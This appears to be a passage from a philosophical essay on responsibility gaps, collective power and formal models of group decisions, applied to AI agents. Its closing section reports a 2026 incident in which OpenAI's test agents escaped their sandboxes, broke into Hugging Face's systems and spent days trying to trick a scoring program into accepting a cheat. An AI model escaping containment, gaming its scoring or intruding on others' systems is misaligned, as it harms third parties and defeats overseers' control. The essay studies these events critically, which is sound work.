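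Sometimes so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. He thinks we can still blame individuals far more often than we do, because many of their excuses are bad. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would also excuse everyone who would have taken her place, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. A person can meet this test even if she could not have prevented the outcome alone.

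He also distrusts officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. Perhaps regulators had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to insist on more spending on safety. Describing an outcome precisely also helps. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find the person who left out the usual precautions at the well. Precision also helps in judging power, since that person may have had complete power over the precautions but much less over how far the oil spread.

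Thompson admits that even after we have used this method to blame everyone as much as they deserve, the harm may be far greater than all their faults put together. He therefore suggests that we also ask who designed the organisation and who failed to redesign it. People who have the authority and knowledge to correct a dangerous structure, but leave it alone, can be responsible even for a very large harm.

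But an organisation's structure often has many designers too, some of whom left long ago. Thompson notes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though he thinks they usually should have. Suppose a dispatcher notices that the agent's score leaves out whole villages, but only the directors can change the score, and her warning gets lost in a badly run complaints system. She has an excuse because she couldn't fix the problem, and the directors may have one because they didn't know about it, if they had good reason to trust the complaints system. The firm as a whole had the knowledge and the power to prevent the shortage, but nobody in it had both.

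Pettit's solution is to hold the company itself responsible as well as its members. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility but denies that we should attribute it to them. It claims that attributing responsibility to companies achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve otherwise and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Thompson thinks we can fine a company or condemn its behaviour whether or not it is a moral agent, and that its members will bear the consequences either way.

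This dispute matters less for human power. A company can prevent a shortage only if some of its people act, for example by changing a score or sending a van. So if the haulage firm could have prevented the shortage, people in the firm could have prevented it together. Blaming the firm might fill the gap in blame, but the villagers would still need to find out which people could change the agent.

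We should also be careful not to infer that no individual is to blame just because nobody publicly blames one. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its chairmen, who later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". This was a political reason, since the commission had members from both parties, and it is not evidence about what any official could have done or deserved. A company that investigates an accident caused by its own AI system may have similar reasons to say that only its processes failed.

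### Hayward and Lukes on housing

Unlike an organisation, which usually has managers who can change it, a housing market has nobody in charge. For this reason, Clarissa Hayward objects to Lukes's view that the shortage of affordable housing in American cities counts as an effect of power only where identifiable people could make a difference.

During the twentieth century, factories and middle-class white families moved out of older American cities. This reduced the cities' tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable homes. Hayward and Lukes agree that nobody coordinated these movements and that their combined effects were largely unintended. Hayward observes that most people would blame a landlord who discriminates, but not someone who moved her family to a suburb.

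She argues that human choices nevertheless produced these constraints and could change them. Governments and investors put money into suburbs and took it out of cities. American law also lets each municipality decide how to use its land and spend its taxes, so wealthy suburbs can prohibit apartment buildings and keep out people who can't afford a house. Even the officials who vote for such rules are under pressure, because they answer to voters who already own homes there, while people who would need to rent live elsewhere and can't vote in the suburb's elections.

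Federal mortgage policy shows how people's use of power can create lasting social structures. The Federal Housing Administration made home ownership much cheaper for white families, on the condition that they bought in segregated neighbourhoods. It insured mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing from the start of its programme to the early 1960s, but fewer than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The people who designed the policy had power over both groups in a sense Lukes would accept. But the policy also gave white homeowners a lasting interest in property values and exclusive neighbourhoods. Hayward wrote in 2008, when no government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending, that people pursuing those interests continued to produce racial inequality, whether or not they intended to.

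Because Lukes thinks human power is two-way, he replies that structural constraints are not power, and that people are powerless when a structure leaves them no alternative. He denies that this view distracts from unjust structures, since we can study and campaign against a constraint without calling it power. He adds that when Hayward wants people to reshape the constraints on their lives, she is appealing to what they can do collectively, which he calls a form of power that operates within structures and on them.

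The debate after Hurricane Katrina also illustrates his worry that the powerful will blame the system. Some politicians treated the slow response as a system failure, for which everyone and no one was responsible. President Bush accepted responsibility for "the problem, and for the solution", but he never accounted for what he and his officials had failed to do. Two years later, New Orleans still had an acute shortage of homes to rent. The federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps, and its spokesman said people were responsible for finding suitable housing themselves. A local housing advocate replied that badly designed federal levees had caused most of the destruction of affordable homes, and that the government was shirking its responsibility.

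Hayward accepts that people can abuse talk of structure to escape moral responsibility. But she thinks that refusing to call these constraints power could let someone say that an inequality is not wrong because there are no bad men behind it. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended a system of many small municipalities on the ground that people could choose among them by moving. Hayward objects that this treats people who can't afford good schools as though they preferred bad ones.

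Lukes and Hayward are partly arguing about which word has worse consequences, and people can misuse either. They disagree less on substance than it seems. If power is an ability that people have, Lukes is right that a zoning rule has none, but Hayward is also right that people could change the rule. Lukes allows that officials have power if they could make a difference "in alliance with one another", so a structural explanation of the housing shortage does not show that the shortage was beyond human power.

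Whether people have joint power depends largely on whether they can act together. A hundred thousand homeowners could reduce segregation if they all sold to anyone who could pay, but none of them can organise the rest. A state legislature can change the zoning law for all of them at once, so it is easier to show that legislators have joint power over housing than that homeowners do. The tenant farmer in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, whom Hayward and Lukes discuss, faces a similar problem. A tractor driver who is about to knock down his shack explains that if he refuses, someone else will drive the tractor. The driver takes orders from the bank, and the bank takes orders from the East. Refusing wouldn't save the shack, but a legislature might save it by banning such evictions.

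Hayward and Lukes also agree that people can have political responsibility without being at fault. Hayward takes this idea from the political theorist Iris Young. On this view, when many people contribute to an injustice in ways that nobody can disentangle, they share an obligation to try to understand the processes that produce it and to act together to change them. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, proposes a democratic standard by which power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them.

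If political responsibility is a way of answering for something, then legislators and voters answer for the housing shortage, even if none of them is to blame. Housing is therefore a good example of power without blame, but not of power where nobody answers. It is also a doubtful counterexample to the symmetry claim, which concerns only harms for which blame seems fitting. Many people will think that blame doesn't fit a family's decision to move. Others will feel that such a large injustice must be somebody's fault, and housing looks like a responsibility gap only to them.

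The haulage case can take the same form. Suppose four competing firms serve the villages, each using its own careful scheduling agent. Each agent learns to drop the most expensive stops, since a rival usually serves them, and one winter all four drop the same clinic. No firm was careless, because each had good reason to expect the others to deliver. But any firm could have served the clinic, and the regional council could have required them to take turns. By Hayward's standard, the arrangement would be more legitimate if the villagers had a say in what the firms must deliver.

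### Keeping power and losing blame

If people can hold power without facing blame for how they use it, some may prefer to do so. Pettit worries that responsibility gaps would give people a loophole for escaping blame. Yeung's *Responsibility and AI* (2019), a study for the Council of Europe, raises a similar worry about technology companies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote its warning that these companies might enjoy the benefits of AI-driven platforms without the burdens, and its charge that social media companies engage in the "naked exercise of power without responsibility".

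The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a related practice, which they call agency laundering. Someone launders her agency when she hands a decision to a technology and uses it to avoid answering to others for the results. For example, a manager might tell the villagers that "the algorithm decides the routes" without mentioning that he chose the algorithm's score. Because he is still responsible and only hides it, this is closer to an epistemic responsibility gap than to Pettit's loophole.

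Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the loophole doesn't exist. People who arrange for a machine to do something wrong so that they can escape blame may not be directly responsible for what it does, but they are indirectly to blame because they set out to use it in this way. This reply is convincing when people have such a plan. A haulier who wants to abandon unprofitable villages, and buys an AI agent so that he can say he never decided to, is at least as blameworthy as one who cuts the villages from the timetable himself.

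The reply doesn't cover firms that benefit from such an arrangement without having planned it. The vendor might keep the agent's logs secret to protect its technology from competitors. The haulage firm might outsource its complaints desk to save money, and its manager might read only averages because he is busy. Each decision has an ordinary reason, but together they prevent anyone who can stop the agent from learning what it is doing. When the clinic runs out of insulin, everyone at the firm has an excuse, even though the firm could have switched the agent off and has saved money from the arrangement.

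Ordinary negligence sometimes supplies what the reply lacks. After the first shortage, the manager knows what the agent can do. If he leaves it running unchanged and a second clinic runs out, he is to blame even though he never planned to escape blame. Thompson's account goes further, because it covers people who could have redesigned the firm and should have known that its structure was dangerous. It also covers a manager who avoids detailed reports because he would rather not know, since deliberate ignorance is no excuse. Deliberate ignorance is hard to prove, however, because a manager who avoids bad news can look exactly like one who is merely busy.

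But if the ignorance is honest and reasonable, nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could use their no-blame point to reply that such a firm hasn't escaped blame, because it never deserved any. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't address the worry about power. The firm still decides what happens to the villages and profits from an arrangement whose harms fall on them.

Competition could spread such arrangements without anyone intending it. Suppose that half of the hauliers in a country happen to give their managers detailed reports on every village. Those managers learn about neglected clinics, so they must either pay for extra stops or take the blame. The other hauliers have lower costs, and their managers feel less guilt. If customers choose the cheapest carrier, the firms whose managers know least will grow. No manager has set up a loophole, so the reply from Veluwenkamp and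 Hindriks does not identify anyone the villagers can blame.

Liability can remove some of this advantage. The Council of Europe's *Focus on responsible AI* (2019), which summarises Yeung's study, reports that experts want governments to make companies that profit from AI bear the consequences of its harmful effects. Such a rule works only if victims don't have to prove that the company intended the harm. If the villagers had to prove intention, a firm that never planned to neglect them would pay nothing. Hayward draws a similar contrast in American discrimination law, where a pattern of discriminatory effects was once enough to trigger a remedy, but later Supreme Courts required proof that a public agent intended to discriminate.

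Thompson proposes appointing overseers before anything goes wrong, with a duty to monitor how an organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If the haulage firm had given someone the job of checking that the agent served every village, her ignorance of the missing stop would have been much harder to excuse. Thompson warns that overseers must be independent and well informed, and that these requirements conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. An overseer also needs enough authority to get things changed. If she could only write reports that the directors were free to ignore, the firm would have someone to blame who had no power over the agent.

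## What formal models say about prevention and responsibility

An overseer who can only write reports may take the blame for a harm she could not have stopped. Computer scientists who model group decisions often rule this out by counting a person as responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it. On that definition, if nobody is responsible for an outcome, nobody could have prevented it alone. The models are useful for working out who could have prevented what, but they support the symmetry claim only to the extent that the definition is a good one.

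### Responsibility as a strategy to prevent

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a group decision as a tree. The tree branches wherever someone has a choice, and each path ends in one of two outcomes, Yes or No. Their first example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President decides whether to authorise a launch. If he does, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.

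To find the nodes from which an agent can secure an outcome, Naumov and Tao work backwards from the ends of the tree:

- Every end point with that outcome counts.
- An earlier node counts if the agent has an action there that leads to a node that counts, whatever the other agents do.

Each officer can guarantee from the start that there will be no launch, because she can leave her key alone if the President authorises one. None of the three can guarantee a launch, because the others could stop it.

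Naumov and Tao call an agent counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some node on the path that the group actually took, she could have secured the other outcome. So if the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are responsible in this sense. Naumov and Tao base this definition on the principle of alternate possibilities, which Frankfurt attacked with his story about Black and Jones.

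If an enemy attacks and the President doesn't order a counterattack, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because nobody could have secured a launch alone. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, even though the outcome need not be harmful or seem to call for blame. We can call it a formal gap to distinguish it from a gap in blame. A formal gap is an outcome that no agent could have prevented alone at any point on the path. Because this definition already ties responsibility to power, formal gaps can't be evidence that the two go together.

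A formal responsibility gap also doesn't imply that people lacked power over the outcome. The President brought about the failure to retaliate, because once he declined to authorise a launch, nothing the officers did could change the outcome. He and the two officers together had the power to launch the missiles.

### An operator and a machine

We can apply the definition to an invented case. An operator decides whether to hold a machine back or deploy it. If she holds it back, no harm occurs. If she deploys it, it chooses between a safe action and a harmful one.

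| Operator | Machine | Outcome | Could the operator have secured the opposite? | Could the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | No choice | No harm | No | No |
| Deploys | Safe action | No harm | No | Yes |
| Deploys | Harmful action | Harm | Yes, by holding | Yes |

The operator is responsible for the harm but never for its absence. She could have prevented harm by holding the machine back, but she could not have guaranteed harm, because the machine might have chosen the safe action.

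The operator is in the same position as Himmelreich's drone commander, who could prevent the bombing but could not guarantee it. Himmelreich's test for control requires both abilities, whereas Naumov and Tao require only the power to prevent what happened. Their tree contains no probabilities, so the operator is as responsible for a harm that occurs in one of a million deployments as for one that occurs in half of them. This is hard to accept as an account of blame but makes more sense as an account of answerability, since people may reasonably ask her why she took even a small risk.

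The definition gives a stranger result for good outcomes. Suppose the operator gives up a large profit by holding the machine back because she fears for the people nearby. She has made certain that it won't hurt them, but the definition doesn't count her as responsible for their safety, because she could not have guaranteed that they would be harmed. Her decision produces a formal gap but not a power gap, since she had complete power to keep them safe and used it.

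### Two firms that choose at once

In a second invented case, two firms, North and South, decide at the same moment whether to connect a trading agent to a shared payment network. The agents are identical, and either would crash the network as soon as it was connected, so the network survives only if both firms hold back. *Higher-Order Responsibility* contains a case with the same structure, in which two factories have each stored 20 kg of a pollutant and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river.

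North can't guarantee the network's safety by holding back, because South may deploy, and South is in the same position. So neither firm is responsible for a crash, whether one or both of them deploy, and every possible crash is a formal gap. But there is no power gap, because the firms had joint power to prevent the crash by agreeing to hold back. If we accept the definition of responsibility, this refutes the claim that when nobody is responsible for an outcome, nobody could have prevented it, even with others.

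The definition is too generous as a test of blame. Suppose North deploys and South holds back. North's deployment crashes the network, which would still be running if North had held back too. Most people would blame North, but the definition excuses it because South might have deployed. Asking whether an agent has a strategy that works whatever others do is a sensible test of individual power, but using that test for blame makes "someone else might have done it anyway" an excuse even when nobody else did.

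Logicians have a second definition that gives a better answer here. An agent is responsible for "seeing to it" that something happens if her action guaranteed it. North saw to the crash in this version, and South did not. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) illustrate the difference with a death-row prisoner's petition for clemency. In many American states, the prisoner lives only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Each refusal guaranteed the execution, so the board and the governor each saw to it. Neither is counterfactually responsible, however, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

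The two definitions together still do not cover every case. Jiang and Naumov describe a team of three dancers, Ann, Bob and Charles, at a salsa competition. A man and a woman from each team must appear at the opening ceremony in costumes of the same colour. The three forget to coordinate, and Ann comes in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue. Nobody's choice guaranteed their disqualification, since one of the men could have matched Ann, and nobody could have ruled it out alone. Together, they could have prevented it by agreeing on a colour beforehand.

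We could hold groups responsible as well as individuals. The standard method, described in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. For the network, that group is North and South. This restores the match between responsibility and joint power, again by definition. But it gives a poor answer when only North deploys, because the smallest group that could have secured the network's safety still includes South, which did nothing wrong.

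### The elected-dictatorship theorem

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a node if she can secure either outcome from there. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every path through the tree contains a node at which someone is a dictator. Different people may be dictators on different paths, and no vote is required. Their main theorem is that if there are only two outcomes and everyone knows all earlier choices, a mechanism has no formal gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

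One half of this is easy to prove, because a dictator could have secured either outcome and so could have prevented whichever one occurred. For the other half, suppose that a mechanism has no formal gap but that one path has no dictator. Someone is responsible for the outcome of that path, so the path contains a first node at which some agent, X, can secure one of the outcomes, say Yes. X is not a dictator, so X can't also secure No from there. X can then follow a strategy for Yes while the others act so that X never becomes able to secure No. Nobody else can secure No in the meantime, because X can secure Yes. The group therefore arrives at Yes, and nobody could have prevented it at any point. This is a formal gap, which contradicts the assumption.

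Two examples show what the theorem implies. In the first, a Senate has only two members, and the Vice President breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President is a dictator and is responsible for the result. If they agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have secured the opposite result alone. In the second, a university dean can say yes, say no, or pass the decision to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member can secure either result alone, but the dean is responsible for whatever they decide, because he could have decided the opposite himself. Delegating doesn't remove his responsibility, which is what defenders of delegation would expect. An operator who deploys a machine differs from the dean because she could not have produced both outcomes herself.

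The theorem shows that a group must have a dictator if someone is always to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. In the operator's tree, the only formal gap is at the end point where she holds the machine back and nobody gets hurt. We could close it by giving her a button that guarantees harm, because she could then secure either outcome from the start, but nobody would think this an improvement. If we require a responsible agent only for harms, we don't need a dictator. The missile rule, for example, has no gap for launches, even though no one under that rule can launch a missile alone.

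The theorem also fails once there are three possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao give a counterexample in which one agent can prevent any particular outcome, although nobody is ever a dictator. A simple case is a regional council that must supply a clinic by van, courier or drone. The council rules out one method, and the clinic's manager chooses between the other two. The manager is responsible for the method used because he could have prevented it by choosing the other one. But neither party is a dictator, because the manager can't choose the method the council ruled out, and the council can't decide which of the other two he chooses. Most real decisions have more than two outcomes, so the theorem gives little reason to think that accountable institutions must be dictatorial.

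### Machines as agents

The theorem applies to agents of any kind, so a machine can be the dictator. If a machine chooses between harm and safety at the first node and no human can intervene, the mechanism is an elected dictatorship with no formal gap. But no human is responsible for anything the machine does, which is the situation that worried Matthias. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that their formal sense of a gap differs from the sense that concerns a machine's lack of moral agency.

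Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. We could represent this in the operator's tree by treating her and the machine as one agent. That agent could ensure either harm or safety, so there would be no formal responsibility gap.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show how combining agents can close a responsibility gap. Three factories stand among three lakes, A, B and C, and each must dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes beside it. Two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. The first factory chooses between A and B, then the second between B and C, then the third between A and C. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, the third must kill the fish in one of those lakes. Nobody is responsible, because no factory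 could have guaranteed at any point in this sequence that all the fish would live. If one company owns the second and third factories, it can always save the fish by coordinating them, so it is responsible whenever they die. Putting the first and second factories under one owner would not help, because the third could still kill fish whatever the owner chose.

Common ownership gives a company this power because its managers can tell both factories what to do. Treating the operator and her machine as one agent doesn't give her this power, since she still can't choose the machine's action. Making owners responsible for their machines may be good policy, but it doesn't give them control over what the machines do.

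### A strategy that the agent cannot identify

Everyone in the models so far knows which choices have already been made. In 2017, candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after their votes tied. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Once Alice has arranged the straws, Bob has an action that would win him the seat. Under the original definition, he is therefore responsible if he loses, which is absurd because he didn't know which straw to take.

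Naumov and Tao therefore require an agent to know how to secure the outcome. In the simplest case, this means she has one action that works in every situation she can't tell apart from the actual one. Bob has no such action, because the left straw wins in one arrangement and loses in the other. Naumov and Tao also allow for people who forget things, such as jurors whom a judge tells to ignore some evidence. An agent can still know how to secure an outcome if every action she can take while confused leads to a point where she will know what to do.

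With this stricter definition, the theorem splits into two weaker results:

- If every path contains a node at which someone knows how to secure either outcome, there is always a responsible agent.
- If there is always a responsible agent, every path contains a node at which someone knows how to secure one outcome and has a strategy for the other, though perhaps without knowing what it is.

Neither result holds in reverse. Suppose, for example, that Bob may also withdraw and let Alice have the seat. He then knows how to lose, and he has a way to win but can't identify it. If he draws the wrong straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat, because neither he nor Alice knew how to make him win.

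Unlike Bob, the manager of the haulage firm had a single action that would have worked in all the situations he couldn't distinguish. He couldn't tell whether the agent was serving the clinic in a given week, but his switch would have restored the stop either way. He is therefore responsible for the insulin shortage even under the stricter definition.

So the stricter definition excuses Bob but not the manager. It requires that an agent knew how to prevent an outcome, whereas the knowledge condition for blame requires that he knew, or should have known, that the outcome was coming. The definition therefore can't explain why many people would think the manager blameless.

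### More than one responsible agent

When several people in a group are responsible, it can also be hard to know whom to approach. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) say that responsibility diffuses when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. In their example, Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto, so each can blame the other.

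A formal proof shows that if agents act in turn with full knowledge of earlier choices, and responsibility never diffuses, the mechanism must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator by leaving no individual voter responsible for the result. The proof doesn't cover this case because the voters don't act in turn.

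The result for two agents applies to the operator and her machine if we count the machine as an agent. Neither can decide everything from the start, so there must be some outcome for which both are responsible, which in this case is harm. An engineer could avoid this shared responsibility by taking away the machine's choice, so that the operator decides everything. The engineer could also take away the operator's power to hold the machine back, but this would leave no human responsible and give humans less power.

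The order in which people choose can remove a formal gap, create diffusion, or do both. If Ann chooses her costume first and the men can see it, Bob and Charles can each save the team by matching her, so both are responsible if it is disqualified. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. Order does not remove the gap in the clemency case. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have secured clemency without him.

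Checking a mechanism for responsibility gaps or diffusion can be hard. With 30 agents who each have two options, there are 2³⁰ combinations of choices, or more than a billion, though the rule that turns choices into outcomes may fit on one line. Jiang and Naumov prove that, under standard assumptions about the limits of computation, no efficient procedure can check every mechanism written in this compact form for either problem. Checking for gaps belongs to a harder class of problems than checking for diffusion, but checking that a mechanism has neither is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

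Mohsen and Naumov regard several responsible agents as an advantage, and they define a mechanism as having peer k-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, a company uses AI agents to decide where six factories dump their waste. Each of three lakes has four factories beside it, and the fish die only if all four use the same lake. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, each can send one of its three loads to each lake. The other agent can add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, so either agent can save the fish even if the other malfunctions or turns rogue. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever redistributing control can achieve k-oversight, *k* agents are enough. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such an arrangement if one exists.

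The arrangement that Naumov and Tao call diffusion is the one that Mohsen and Naumov call oversight. The two papers differ in the purpose they give responsibility. A victim who wants one clear answer would prefer one responsible agent, while people who want to prevent the harm would prefer several agents who can each stop it, as long as they don't all leave it to each other. But both agents in the factory example are machines, and machines can provide two-oversight even when humans have no power to intervene. A company that wants humans to keep power over its waste must therefore make sure that people can stop the agents as well.

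### Responsibility for a gap

When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* calls this second-order responsibility. For example, a conference paper may go unreviewed because the chair never assigned a reviewer. No reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

Suppose North now decides before South, and South sees what North does. If North holds back and South deploys, South is responsible for the crash because it could have prevented it. If North deploys, the network crashes whatever South does. Nobody is then responsible in the original sense, since North could not have guaranteed that South would hold back. But North is second-order responsible, because if it had held back, either the network would have survived or South would have been responsible for the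 crash.

We can repeat this step for third-order responsibility and beyond. Jiang and Naumov consider *n* agents who each act once in a fixed order, with full knowledge of earlier choices. They prove that if some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, someone is always responsible at order *n* or below. If no combination would have avoided it, nobody is responsible at any order.

These two facts give the symmetry claim its best formal support. In mechanisms of this kind, nobody is responsible at any order exactly when all the agents together lacked the power to prevent the harm. The result isn't about blame, though, and its agents may be machines. It also depends on the agents acting in a fixed order. When North and South choose at the same moment, holding back doesn't let North guarantee that someone will be responsible, because South may still deploy. Neither firm is then responsible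 at any order, though together they could have prevented the crash.

Second-order responsibility also probably does not explain what North did wrong. North's customers would object that it crashed the network, and it would be odd to tell them that its real offence was leaving nobody responsible for the crash. The seeing-to-it definition explains their complaint better. Second-order responsibility is more useful for someone like the conference chair, whose job is to make sure somebody is in charge.

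### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga use a different definition, which limits each agent's share of responsibility according to how well it can predict the outcome. They prove with a short calculation that no scheme can meet all four of their requirements in certain loops of humans and machines.

Tibebu and Shemtaga model a loop of *n* agents, at least one of them human. Each machine in the loop has two autonomy scores, one for acting without approval and one for having independent information, and *L* is the lowest product of any machine's two scores. They argue that no agent in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*. No agent's share of responsibility can then exceed 1 − *L*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). But the shares must add up to 1, because only agents in the loop contributed to these outcomes. This is impossible if *L*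 is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon.

In a loop of one doctor and two AI systems, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. If *L* is 0.175, as in Tibebu and Shemtaga's hypothetical hospital, the limit is 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, and the problem doesn't arise. It also doesn't arise without a loop. If officials review an AI system's drafts but the system doesn't adapt to their responses, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the system is.

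Tibebu and Shemtaga test their model on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, and the threshold appears where the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent, because nobody has yet estimated the autonomy scores for systems in use. The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mix of following its supervisor and acting on its own, and that the feedback in the loop settles into a stable pattern.

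The conclusion depends heavily on the requirements. If the shares need to add up to only half of full responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If it is enough that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome, the impossibility disappears. Adding agents to the smallest loop also raises the threshold, which reaches 0.9 for a loop of ten. This seems to imply that a hospital could make its staff easier to hold accountable just by passing each decision through more people, which would be surprising.

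The limit on shares is the most doubtful requirement. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and the stranger dies. Most people would hold the man fully responsible, because the risk he could foresee was more than enough reason not to pull the trigger. But he could predict the death with a probability of only 1/6, so the limit allows him at most a sixth of the responsibility, and there is nobody else to bear the rest. The requirements therefore conflict even without a machine or loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that fair schemes exist below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the contributors' abilities to predict an outcome add up to at least 1.

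The limit also has little to do with the doctor's power to prevent harm. Suppose a doctor in a loop with two AI systems can predict a patient's death with a probability of at most 0.1, but can ignore both systems and treat the patient safely herself. If the patient dies, Tibebu and Shemtaga would give her at most a tenth of the responsibility, because they measure what she could foresee. Naumov and Tao would count her as responsible without qualification, because she could have prevented the death. Both papers describe her situation correctly, since they measure different things.

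### What definitions can and cannot settle

A definition can't settle whether the symmetry claim is true of blame. If we define responsibility as seeing to an outcome, rather than as individual power to prevent it, some agents are responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented alone, as the clemency board example shows. To choose between these definitions, we have to compare them with judgments about cases, where the same disagreement about blame comes up again.

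Jiang and Naumov give the example of a crash involving Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so in their model he alone is responsible.

Few people would blame the uncle for trying to obey the law. They would want to know whether the lorry was following too closely. If we start the tree a minute earlier, the lorry driver can choose to keep a safe distance, and he becomes responsible too. The definition is the same in both trees, but it doesn't specify when a tree should start. Defenders of tracing face the same problem when they decide how far back to look for a drunk driver's choices. Someone who wanted to protect a machine's operator from blame could likewise start the tree after she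 had deployed it.

Whether an agent could have prevented a harm also depends on how the harm is described. In the three-lakes case, suppose the factories choose at the same moment, and the first two both dump into Lake B. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, each of those two factories could have prevented it by using its other lake. But none of the three factories could have prevented the harm alone if it is the death of fish in any lake. Mohsen and Naumov have to choose a description before they can begin the calculation. They choose the broader one for a moral reason, since they don't want to count a factory as preventing harm when it may only move the harm elsewhere.

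Once people agree on when the tree starts, what counts as harm and who the agents are, they can use a model to answer questions that are otherwise easy to get wrong. It can show that North and South had power only together, or that an extra supervisor would add nothing because she would act too late. But a model can't show how much checking the villagers could reasonably expect of the manager, so it can't show whether he is to blame for the shortage.

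## Who controlled and who answered in recent AI incidents and law

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The main dispute in the lawsuit is also how much checking people could reasonably have expected. Unlike the invented insulin case, this incident left dated records of what people saw and what they could still do about it. For this and similar incidents, we can therefore ask who could have prevented the harm, who knew enough to see a reason to prevent it, who answered for it, and who paid or faced punishment.

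### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a research model it never intended to release could find and exploit security flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate agents from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. They broke into parts of the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July.

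Nobody told the agents to do this. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. Like the haulage firm's agent, they pursued a score at the expense of what people wanted it to measure.

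This is close to what Matthias feared, because learning machines caused a harm that nobody ordered or specifically predicted. But people at OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to the tests. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them.
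- **5 July:** After another alert, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents got onto the internet again the next day.
- **20 July:** After a further alert the day before, OpenAI stopped the tests and blocked anyone from running them.

OpenAI could have cancelled testing on 7 July, as it did on 20 July. That would have kept the agents from taking part, however ingenious they were. So there was no power gap, even though OpenAI had little control over what the agents did once a test was running.

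Hugging Face also had some power to prevent the break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* mentions two flaws in Hugging Face's software that the agents used, and the company's engineers could have fixed them. Few people would blame the engineers for flaws they had no reason to suspect. They are a real example of people who had power over a harm and a good excuse for not preventing it, but this doesn't create a responsibility gap if someone at OpenAI is to blame.

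Whether anyone at OpenAI is to blame depends mainly on what people there knew. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the message board in early July. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

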